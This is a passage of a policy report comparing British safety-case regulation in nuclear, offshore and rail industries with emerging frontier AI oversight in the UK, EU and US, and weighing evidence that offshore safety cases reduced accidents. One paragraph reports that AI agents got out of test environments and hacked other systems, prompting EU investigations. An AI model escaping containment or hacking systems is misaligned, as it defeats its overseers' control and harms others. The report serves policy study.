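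| Prohibition notice | 1974 Act, section 22 | HSE closed the stairs to the Captain platform's helideck in April 2013 |
| Refusal of a safety case, certificate or exemption | Offshore regulations of 2015, regulations 17 and 18; similar powers in rail law | The rail regulator refused to let West Coast Railways keep running old carriages without central door locking; the High Court upheld this in December 2023 |
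| Control or shutdown under a licence | Nuclear Installations Act 1965, section 4 | In January 2001 nuclear inspectors set limits that forced Sellafield's operator to reduce its stock of highly radioactive liquid waste |
| Revocation of a licence | 1965 Act, section 5 | No well-known use as a punishment |
| Prosecution and unlimited fine | 1974 Act, section 33 and Schedule 3A | A court fined Total £1.125 million in December 2015 for a gas leak at its Elgin platform; another fined Network Rail £6.7 million in September 2023 for a derailment that killed three people |
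| Imprisonment | 1974 Act, up to two years; section 37 covers directors | The owner of a rail maintenance firm went to prison in 2006, though for manslaughter |
| Corporate manslaughter | Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, section 1 | Apparently no conviction in the three industries |

A prohibition notice is the quickest way to stop a dangerous activity. An inspector who believes an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can serve one without showing that anybody has broken the law, and it can take effect at once. An improvement notice is for breaches of the law and gives the company at least 21 days to fix them.

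Fingleton writes that companies cannot appeal against these notices, but section 24 of the 1974 Act lets them appeal to an employment tribunal. Chevron appealed after inspectors judged that corrosion had made the stairs to its helideck unsafe. Later tests showed that the metal was strong enough, and the tribunal cancelled the notice. In February 2018 the Supreme Court held that the tribunal had been right to consider those tests. An AI developer could use a similar appeal to argue that a regulator had misread an evaluation, although its evidence would rarely be as clear as a strength test on steel.

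Regulators can also punish a company for departing from its own plan. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for not following the cybersecurity plan that ONR had approved, even though no evidence showed that hackers had exploited the weaknesses. Offshore companies must likewise follow the safety case that the regulator accepted. Without a rule like this, a company could win approval with a good document and then ignore it.

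### How heavy the penalties are

Fines have no legal maximum, but courts have rarely, if ever, gone above £10 million for a nuclear, offshore or rail accident. Network Rail and Sellafield Ltd are publicly owned, so their fines largely move money within the public sector. Fines also come late. Network Rail was fined three years after the derailment, and Total more than three years after the leak. An AI developer might replace a model several times in that period.

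Prison sentences are rare, but one followed a 2004 accident at Tebay, in Cumbria, where a runaway wagon killed four track workers. Mark Connolly, whose firm supplied the wagon, had disabled its brakes. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he received nine years, which the Court of Appeal cut to seven.

Large companies have been much harder to convict of manslaughter. After a train crash at Southall killed seven people in 1997, the manslaughter case against Great Western Trains collapsed because prosecutors had no guilty individual senior enough to be treated as the company itself. It paid a £1.5 million fine under the 1974 Act instead. The 2007 Act removed this obstacle by letting courts consider how senior management organised the work.

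Occidental never faced criminal charges over Piper Alpha, the disaster that led to the offshore safety case regime. It had already been convicted over the death of a worker in 1987, but that conviction had not led it to repair its permit-to-work system.

### Whether the threat or the dialogue does the work

Regulators seldom use their strongest powers. One common explanation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued for in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), is that a regulator can rely on persuasion because everyone knows what it could do if persuasion failed. Offshore companies promised improvements before the HSE accepted their first safety cases, which fits this account because an operator that knew a refusal would close its platform had a strong reason to promise them.

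The other explanation is that companies act on an inspector's advice because it is good. A reactor's owner does not want an accident that would destroy it, and an outside specialist may notice a fault that the company's engineers missed. The good relationships that nuclear companies described to Radov and colleagues fit this explanation, and the companies might have made many of the same changes even if ONR had had no powers.

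Refusals would be rare under either explanation, so a regulator without legal powers is a more useful comparison. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, oversees the safety of Britain's military nuclear programmes. According to Fingleton, its authorisations largely mirror ONR's licences, but its authority comes from the ministry's policy rather than statute. It can make recommendations and take its concerns to the ministry's leaders, but it cannot enforce the law as ONR can.

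If compliance depended entirely on legal threats, military sites should be noticeably less willing to comply. Fingleton's taskforce proposes merging the defence regulator into ONR to reduce duplication and make better use of staff and technical expertise. It does not argue that a lack of legal powers has made military sites less safe. This mildly supports the view that dialogue works by itself.

The two systems are hard to compare because some of the most important military sites, including Aldermaston, also hold an ONR licence, and because secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the results. The defence regulator can appeal to people who control the budget and can give orders, which may be as effective as going to court. But the ministry approved its own safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and the disaster that followed shows how badly scrutiny within one organisation can fail.

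Enforcement powers probably matter most when a safety measure is expensive and the company believes it is unnecessary. A regulator may be able to get a valve replaced through dialogue alone. It would have been harder to keep the Hunterston reactor idle for more than two years that way, or to persuade West Coast Railways to pay for new door locks after the company had gone to court to avoid it. Disputes over frontier AI models would often involve expensive measures too, because a developer could lose its lead over competitors during a delay.

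### Testing by consent in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has even less authority than the defence regulator, because no minister or general commands both the institute and the companies whose models it tests.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) says this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the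 US government to widen access.

The British government did not deny the report. According to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026), it replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

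Those fears grew on 25 September, when Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

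The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But it had lost and regained access through decisions by two American companies and the US government, without any change in British law. By contrast, a nuclear licensee that withheld a safety case from ONR would be committing a crime.

A British law on releases might not have helped in September, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and could have argued that it had released nothing in Britain. Parliament could guarantee access in such a case only by attaching the duty to something else the company does in the country, such as selling its other models.

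### The ten gaps

On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

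In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee called the institute's work invaluable but pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator". It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or learn of incidents, or that anyone will act when a company and public officials disagree about a risk.

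The committee named ten gaps. Most of them correspond to something that the older industries already have:

| Gap named by the committee | Nearest counterpart in the older industries |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | HSE's limits on tolerable risk |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Inspectors' powers under section 20 |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent verifiers on offshore installations |
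| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Nuclear hold points |
| Evidence of safety before release | The safety case |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | Reporting duties under workplace safety law |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Prohibition notices and directed shutdown |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No close counterpart: an operator can shut a reactor down, but a developer cannot recall published model weights |
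| Liability and redress | A nuclear operator's liability for damage without proof of fault |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employment law that protects workers who report dangers to a regulator |

The committee did not think that closing these gaps one at a time would be enough. It suggested five approaches that might have to work together, including targeted legislation, an international convention and a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would resemble the general duties in the 1974 Act. The committee also acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. By contrast, every reactor that ONR licenses is in Britain.

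A second parliamentary committee had criticised the existing law two months earlier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates their work. It also found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. British safety law, by contrast, usually puts the duty on whoever creates the risk.

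Some existing British law already applies to AI. The 1974 Act covers AI that employers use at work, so an HSE inspector could stop a factory from running a dangerous AI-controlled robot. A company whose gross negligence with an AI system caused a death in Britain could in principle be charged with corporate manslaughter. But the inspector's powers are directed at the workplace rather than the model, and a manslaughter charge is possible only after someone has died.

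### What the British government has offered

The government has been reluctant to legislate. In a letter to the committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote only that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the Labour Party conference soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

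John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, considers this an overstatement. Developers may train on material that they own or have licensed. If they use other material, the owners can sue them, but the state is unlikely to prosecute. Copyright law therefore makes training expensive without giving any official the power to stop it on safety grounds. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed an actual ban in a private member's bill. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

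By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027. The closest it has come to replying so far was on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to MPs. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. The independent verifiers might work inside the AI companies.

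Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, welcomed the principles as similar to the committee's own. Verification and incident reporting would address two of the ten gaps. Burnham said that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but he did not propose a regulator with the power to intervene. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation leading into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on nations to unite behind the principle of human control.

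Byrne also complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons for a redaction, but an evaluator who depends on the company's consent can do little to dispute it.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

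Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 92 lets it test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, roughly 150 times Network Rail's £6.7 million fine.

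The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, or explicitly require them to argue that the model is safe. However, developers that sign an accompanying code of practice agree to send the Commission what is in effect a safety case for each new model. This report must explain in detail why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable, what safety margins they allowed and what circumstances would undermine their reasoning. But signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Even a signatory may release the model before anyone at the Commission has judged the argument.

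The first major test of these powers may be close. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers think the law does not cover such tests, because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers begin only after one of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, whereas ONR's powers apply before nuclear fuel arrives on a site.

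### American states and federal agencies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts companies to choose their own methods for managing risk and to disclose their evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. The report presents the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy and predicts that California will need stronger measures later.

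California's law follows the goal-setting model but barely specifies a goal. A developer could publish an accurate report describing a serious danger and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, much as ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd for not following its cybersecurity plan. However, ONR had approved Sellafield's plan, whereas a Californian developer writes its framework alone and can later weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

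California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes. A penalty of this size might embarrass the company, but it would cost less than delaying an important model.

*Trust but Verify* reports that New York and Illinois have passed laws inspired by California's. New York's legislature first approved a bill that would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's approach. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

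The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Its powers to compel documents and testimony are comparable to those in section 20 of Britain's 1974 Act.

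The FTC is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that called a model safe while hiding evidence to the contrary might be guilty of deception. The FTC could also argue that releasing a dangerous model was unfair to consumers, but it would have to prove that the release caused or was likely to cause them substantial injury. The agency would therefore carry the burden of proof, which a safety case regime places on the company.

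The US government has also shown that it can block access to a model quickly. Kelly recounts that in June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users from both models. Jones reports that the Department of Commerce was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The restrictions are the closest frontier AI has come to a prohibition notice. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and do not protect Americans from a dangerous American model.

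### The powers compared

| British power in the older industries | UK law on frontier AI | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and access | None; the institute relies on consent | Yes, including access to the model | The FTC can demand documents and testimony; states receive reports |
| Order an improvement | None aimed at models | Yes | Through court action or settlements |
| Order a stop | None aimed at models | Yes, after release | Export controls, for foreign users |
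| Refuse permission before release | None | None | None in statute; some developers have agreed to reviews |
| Fine | None aimed at models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Imprison, or convict of corporate manslaughter | General criminal law only | None in the AI Act | None in the state laws on frontier AI |
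| Require an argument that the system is safe | None | Only from companies that sign the code | None; the state laws require disclosure |

The EU's maximum fine for frontier AI developers is far larger than any fine British courts have imposed in the nuclear, offshore or rail industries, but there is no point at which a developer must wait for a regulator's permission. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, though it has to find the danger and build its case while people are using the model. If the developer has published the weights, the order cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

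The two remaining ingredients of a safety case regime, a written safety argument and official scrutiny, now exist in different places. Signatories of the EU's code write an argument that their models are acceptably safe, but no official has to accept it. In the United States, the White House persuaded two companies to hold models back from British testers while its own officials checked them, but no statute sets out what the companies must prove or how they could appeal. Chevron took its dispute over a staircase to a tribunal and won, but an AI developer that gave way to informal pressure would have no notice to challenge, and the public would have no published reasons to examine.

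## Whether offshore safety cases reduced accidents

Of the three industries, offshore oil and gas comes closest to providing a test of safety cases. British operators worked under detailed rules until the early 1990s, and by the end of 1995 every installation needed an accepted safety case. If safety cases prevent accidents, accidents should have fallen after the change, and by more than in countries that kept other systems. Investigators should also be able to trace particular repairs or new procedures to the writing or review of a safety case.

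Each of these kinds of evidence has a weakness. A fall in accidents after 1992 might have a cause other than safety cases. Comparisons with other countries are complicated by differences in wells, weather and trade unions as well as laws. Tracing a repair to a safety case doesn't show that the repair prevented an accident.

### What the general reviews found

Researchers who have looked across several industries for evidence that safety cases reduce accidents have found very little. Advocates often cite a 2012 report by the Health Foundation, which calls safety cases accepted best practice in Britain. The study behind it covered cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), specialists quickly reviewed the literature on their own industries in early 2011, two other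 experts checked each review, and participants discussed the results at a workshop.

The team found that industries had adopted safety cases because writing down the reasons for thinking a system safe seems obviously better than leaving them unstated. It found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Airliners have extremely low accident rates, yet their certification does not require a safety case. Advocates who cite this research are right that safety cases are accepted practice, but the research also counts against treating that acceptance as proof of success.

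*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a NASA report by Rinehart, Rowanhill and Knight (2017), reviews more than 50 sources and draws on interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It identifies seven claimed benefits, such as better-organised information and clearer responsibilities, and sets out the evidence for and against each. Buhl and colleagues rely on this report for their claim that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

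Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. They say that Rinehart's findings come entirely from existing literature and practitioners' own accounts, and that the seven claims are too broad to test. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so the criticism comes from inside the field. They also want researchers to ask whether safety cases achieve more than other safety work would for the same money and effort.

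Habli and colleagues sketch a study that could help show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Some aviation software teams would write a structured safety case, while others would keep a detailed list of hazards or produce the usual certification documents. Researchers would then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years. Habli and colleagues concede that industry may never pay for such a study, and suggest observing real projects instead.

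Two criticisms from 2011 still shape the debate. Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Alan Wassyng and colleagues doubted that software regulators should rely on safety cases, and preferred detailed standards for each type of product, as in other branches of engineering.

Habli and colleagues reply that some criticisms wrongly assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. They accept that confirmation bias is a real risk, but note that nobody has measured the effect of most other safety activities either. That last point is a fair answer to critics who single out safety cases as unproven, but it gives a regulator no reason to prefer safety cases to detailed standards.

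### What companies changed and what they spent

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its interim evaluation in 1995, before the deadline for having safety cases accepted. The Aberdeen researchers surveyed managers at 21 companies, collected 1,102 questionnaires from workers, mostly at heliports, and asked the companies what they had spent. HSE staff analysed the safety cases.

The managers overwhelmingly thought the new regulations had improved how the industry managed safety. They said that writing a safety case had made them rank risks and spend money where it mattered most. But only nine of the 21 companies directly credited the regulations with shaping their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was the Cullen Report.

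Among the workers, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. More than a fifth believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of this confidence rested on a misunderstanding. These opinions are good evidence that attitudes had changed, but much weaker evidence about the risk of an explosion, which few of the people surveyed had experienced.

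The spending figures are more concrete. Nineteen companies reported the following extra costs, in the prices of the time:

| Spending | Before the regulations took effect, 1988–92 | On safety cases, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown valves required by the 1989 regulations | £465 million | Not included |
| Other equipment and structural work | £289 million | £780 million |
| Writing safety cases | Not included | £135 million |
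| Management, training, consultants and other costs | £123 million | £57 million |
| Total | £878 million | £971 million |

Nearly half the money went on work that predated the regulations. More than four-fifths went on equipment and structures, including £202 million for temporary refuges between 1992 and 1995. Yet most managers thought that changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more than new hardware. They could be right, because a change that costs little can prevent an expensive accident. For example, the companies spent only £4.9 million on improving permit-to-work systems, although the failure of such a system had led to the first explosion on Piper Alpha.

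The researchers estimated that safety cases had cost the whole industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, in 1995 prices. All the extra safety spending since Piper Alpha came to between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion. The operators' association gave a total of £5 billion for 219 installations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995). The companies surveyed could quantify less than £20 million of benefits, though all of them said there were others they could not measure.

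### What the reviewers caught

The best evidence for offshore safety cases comes from HSE's record of its own reviews. By the end of March 1995, its specialists had sent 13 formal notes on problems that companies had to solve before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of these notes, about 45% concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and 15% management systems.

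The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists 12 examples of major changes that followed. After specialists questioned whether a floating platform's moorings might fail catastrophically, its operator replaced six mooring lines. Another company agreed to protect the routes to its lifeboats from heat. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it, so the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE formally refused no safety cases for existing installations in this period, but its objections could still keep an installation out of British waters, as happened with this rig.

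These examples partly answer Leveson. Companies did submit arguments that were too favourable to their installations. Outside specialists caught some of the faults, but the examples do not show how many they missed. In two of the 12, a device for separating gas from drilling mud did not meet existing British standards, which an inspector could have found under the old rules.

### The 70% reduction that was a forecast

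In the evaluation, HSE compared the risk before and after planned improvements for 13 safety cases that contained enough data. The installations had about 2,250 workers, including those on leave, or about 8% of the offshore workforce. Their expected deaths fell from 4 to 1.19 a year, a reduction of about 70%.

This reduction was an estimate based on risks that the companies and their contractors had calculated, and the lower figure assumed that they would finish all the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. At the other ten installations, expected deaths fell by a little over half. The companies also had commercial reasons for the work on the three old platforms, and HSE thought it unlikely that the regulations alone explained the reduction.

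The starting figure also looks too high to apply to the whole industry. If 8% of the workforce could expect 4 deaths a year, the same rate across the full workforce would mean 50, or another Piper Alpha roughly every three years. That is far more than had occurred in British waters. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the calculations exaggerated the risk. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a comparison of before and after. An error that inflates both figures equally would cancel out, but a mistake about how much a new refuge or valve would help would not.

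The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The detailed study found "a potential for a reduction" of about 70%, while the evaluation's opening summary reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". A 1996 article by an HSE author in the Oil & Gas Journal then presented the reduction as already achieved and credited it to the safety case regime. An advocate who cited only the article would therefore present a forecast as a measured result and credit the regime alone for a reduction with several possible causes.

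### Deaths and gas leaks since 1992

No accident in British waters since 1988 has approached the scale of Piper Alpha, but on its own this is weak evidence that safety cases reduced the risk. Britain began producing gas offshore in 1967, so the 1995 deadline for safety cases falls near the middle of the industry's history. Even if the yearly chance of such a disaster had never changed, a single disaster would have had a nearly even chance of falling in the earlier half. More installations operated in the later half, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but still weak.

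Ordinary deaths on installations are also too rare to settle whether safety cases reduced accidents. HSE's figures imply a workforce of about 28,000 in the mid-1990s, so one extra death in a year would raise the fatality rate by 3.6 per 100,000 workers. In most years since then, no more than a few people have died on installations. The worst accidents have been helicopter crashes, four of which killed 38 people between 2002 and 2013, but these provide little evidence on whether safety cases prevent fires and explosions.

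Oil and gas leaks are a more useful measure of safety than explosions, because they are much more common and any of them could lead to one. The Health and Safety Executive's database of these leaks began in October 1992, on the recommendation of the Cullen inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, so it has no comparable figures for the years when detailed rules applied instead of safety cases. To find out whether safety cases work for AI, a regulator would need to start recording incidents before it requires safety cases.

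In the late 1990s, HSE recorded well over 100 leaks a year that it classed as major or significant. The number fell to 61 in 2008/09, then rose to 85 the following year. Between those two years, the combined rate of deaths and major injuries also rose, from 106 to about 190 per 100,000 workers. Much of the fall in leaks came after HSE had accepted companies' safety cases, during a campaign by HSE and the industry aimed specifically at leaks. The campaign explains the fall at least as well as the safety cases do, though it may have worked better because companies had already analysed their hazards.

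Several other changes affected the record too:

| Change | Likely effect on the figures |
|---|---|
| New shutdown valves and other equipment from 1988 | Reduced the danger before any company had an accepted safety case |
| Transfer of regulation to HSE in 1991 | May have improved inspection whatever document companies had to write |
| Ageing platforms | More corrosion and leaks, which could hide a benefit |
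| Smaller crews and more remote operation | Fewer deaths, even if each remaining worker was in as much danger as before |
| Better reporting of leaks and injuries | More recorded incidents, even if the real number had not changed |

Some of these changes make safety cases look more effective than they were and others make them look less effective, so their effects cannot simply be subtracted. Companies also knew from 1990 that safety cases were coming, and some improved their platforms in anticipation. Treating everything before 1993 as independent of safety cases would therefore understate the effect of safety cases.

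HSE had the same problem when it evaluated independent verification, which replaced certification in 1996. No comparable group of installations was still under the old system, so *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* compared verification with a hypothetical in which certification had continued.

AUPEC, a research company in Aberdeen, completed a fuller study for HSE, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999). Acheampong and colleagues still described the empirical evidence as "scanty" in *What Difference Has the Cullen Report Made?* (2021). They used statistical models to look for a relationship between regulation and safety in Britain from 1995 to 2011. Their data begin after the first safety case regulations took effect, so the study cannot provide the missing comparison with earlier years.

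### Poor maintenance behind accepted safety cases

A safety case assumes that fire pumps, valves and alarms will work when the crew needs them. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE tested this assumption in an inspection programme called KP3, which covered nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total. Inspectors found wide differences in maintenance, sometimes between platforms owned by the same company, and the equipment on many installations was in poor condition. Senior managers often did not know enough about the state of their safety-critical equipment.

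The installations inspected under KP3 needed accepted safety cases to operate, so acceptance did not guarantee that the plant matched its description. A similar mismatch between a safety case and the actual aircraft had contributed to the loss of the Nimrod. But KP3 also showed the regime partly correcting itself. Inspectors knew what to examine because companies already had to list their safety-critical equipment. The findings are strong evidence that installations need continuing inspection after their safety cases are accepted, but much weaker evidence that platforms would have been in better condition without safety cases.

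Poor maintenance could be fatal even on platforms with accepted safety cases, such as Shell's Brent Bravo. In September 2003 escaping hydrocarbons killed two workers inside one of the platform's legs, where they were examining a temporary repair to a pipe. Shell admitted safety offences and paid a £900,000 fine.

Australia, which had also adopted offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha, had a major accident in 2009. On 21 August oil and gas began escaping from a well at the Montara field in the Timor Sea. The leak lasted more than ten weeks, and the drilling rig caught fire after all 69 people on board had escaped. A public inquiry found that the cement at the bottom of the well was defective and that the company had never installed one of the caps meant to provide a further barrier.

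Critics can fairly cite Montara as a disaster in a country with a safety case regime, but the national safety regulator examined safety cases for the installations, not the design and integrity of the well. A department of the Northern Territory government oversaw those, and the inquiry strongly criticised it for approving the company's plans with too little scrutiny. Montara is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of leaving a critical hazard outside the safety regulator's review than of a failure of safety cases. Australia later made the national regulator responsible for wells too.

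### Norway and the Gulf of Mexico

The most quoted international comparison comes from the commission that President Obama appointed after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010. The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so the companies alone probably don't explain the difference. American regulation at the time relied mainly on detailed rules.

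However, "European waters" include Norwegian waters, and Norway does not have a British-style safety case regime. Norwegian law sets goals and makes companies responsible for checking their own compliance. The regulator must consent to important stages of work, but it does not formally accept a safety case for each installation. Norway also has strong trade unions and a long tradition of cooperation between workers, companies and the state.

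Norway has also reduced leaks. Its yearly survey of offshore risk recorded roughly 40 of the larger gas leaks a year in the early 2000s and about 10 in 2007. Norway and Britain count leaks differently, so the totals can't establish which country is safer, but Norway's decline shows that leaks can fall sharply without British safety cases. The European advantage is therefore better evidence for features that Britain and Norway share, such as goal-setting law and a specialist regulator, than for the safety case itself.

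### The American debate after Deepwater Horizon

In January 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended that the United States develop a risk-based approach for individual facilities, similar to the North Sea safety case. The commission had good evidence that American regulation needed to change, but no comparable evidence about which part of the European systems explained their better record.

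Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed copying the British system because, as Sujan and colleagues summarise her argument, the American regulator lacked the resources to make it work. This objection could hold even if safety cases had worked in Britain. A weak regulator that receives a long technical argument may approve it without understanding it, and the company can then cite the approval as evidence of safety.

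Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, was more favourable to safety cases. In a 2012 paper on the meaning of "safety case", he described a safety case regime as having five features: a framework for managing hazards, a duty to make the case to the regulator, a competent and independent regulator, the involvement of workers, and a general duty of care. He and Steinzor agreed, however, that safety cases depend on a capable regulator. Studies struggle to isolate the effect of the safety case document itself because a country that adopts all five features changes five things at once.

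The United States did not adopt safety cases offshore. New federal rules required companies to have a safety and environmental management system, and the government reorganised the agency that had both promoted and regulated drilling. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the state adopt safety cases for refineries, according to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*. California tightened its refinery rules in 2017 but did not adopt safety cases.

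The European Union's Directive 2013/30 requires offshore operators to submit a report on major hazards and obtain the regulator's acceptance, which in effect spread the safety case to countries that had not used it. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* explains that Britain added the directive's requirements to its existing regime. Researchers therefore could not use the change to compare British platforms with and without safety cases.

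### The industry's own doubts

By 2018 some specialists in the industry were asking whether the British regime still reduced risk. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants, complained about the length of safety cases and asked whether anyone had evidence that the growth of the regulations had made workers safer. They also asked whether producing the documents mainly kept consultants in well-paid jobs.

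They still wrote that it was "widely accepted" that preparing a safety case during design reduces the risk of major accidents, but they cited no study. Their proposed remedy was to build the document around the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident, explaining how well each item must perform and how the company checks that it does. This seems sensible after KP3, because a neglected fire pump would be harder to overlook in a shorter document.

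The offshore evidence supports some common claims about safety cases much better than others:

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of safety cases made companies correct particular dangers | Supported | HSE's records link its objections to new mooring lines, better fire protection and a withdrawn rig |
| Safety cases made managers consider major hazards more systematically | Supported | Managers at most of the companies surveyed said so, though nobody checked this independently |
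| The reforms after Piper Alpha, taken together, made British platforms safer | Plausible | New valves and refuges dealt with known dangers, but there are no comparable leak figures from before 1992 |
| Safety cases themselves reduced accidents | Plausible | They led to real improvements, but nobody has separated their effect from the other reforms |
| Safety cases cut the risk to workers by 70% | Unsupported | The figure was a forecast for 13 installations, with several possible causes |
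| Safety cases work better than other forms of goal-setting regulation | Unsupported | Norway also reduced leaks, without formally accepting a safety case for each installation |
| An accepted safety case shows that an installation is in good condition | Unsupported | KP3 found poor maintenance on many installations that needed one to operate |

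## What happened to rail safety cases

Offshore operators still write safety cases, but British law required them of railway companies only from 1994 to 2006. The government then required certificates based on a company's safety management system instead, and fatal train crashes became rarer than ever. This makes the railway an awkward precedent for advocates of safety cases for frontier AI, although the change does not prove that rail safety cases had failed.

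### Who approved the safety cases

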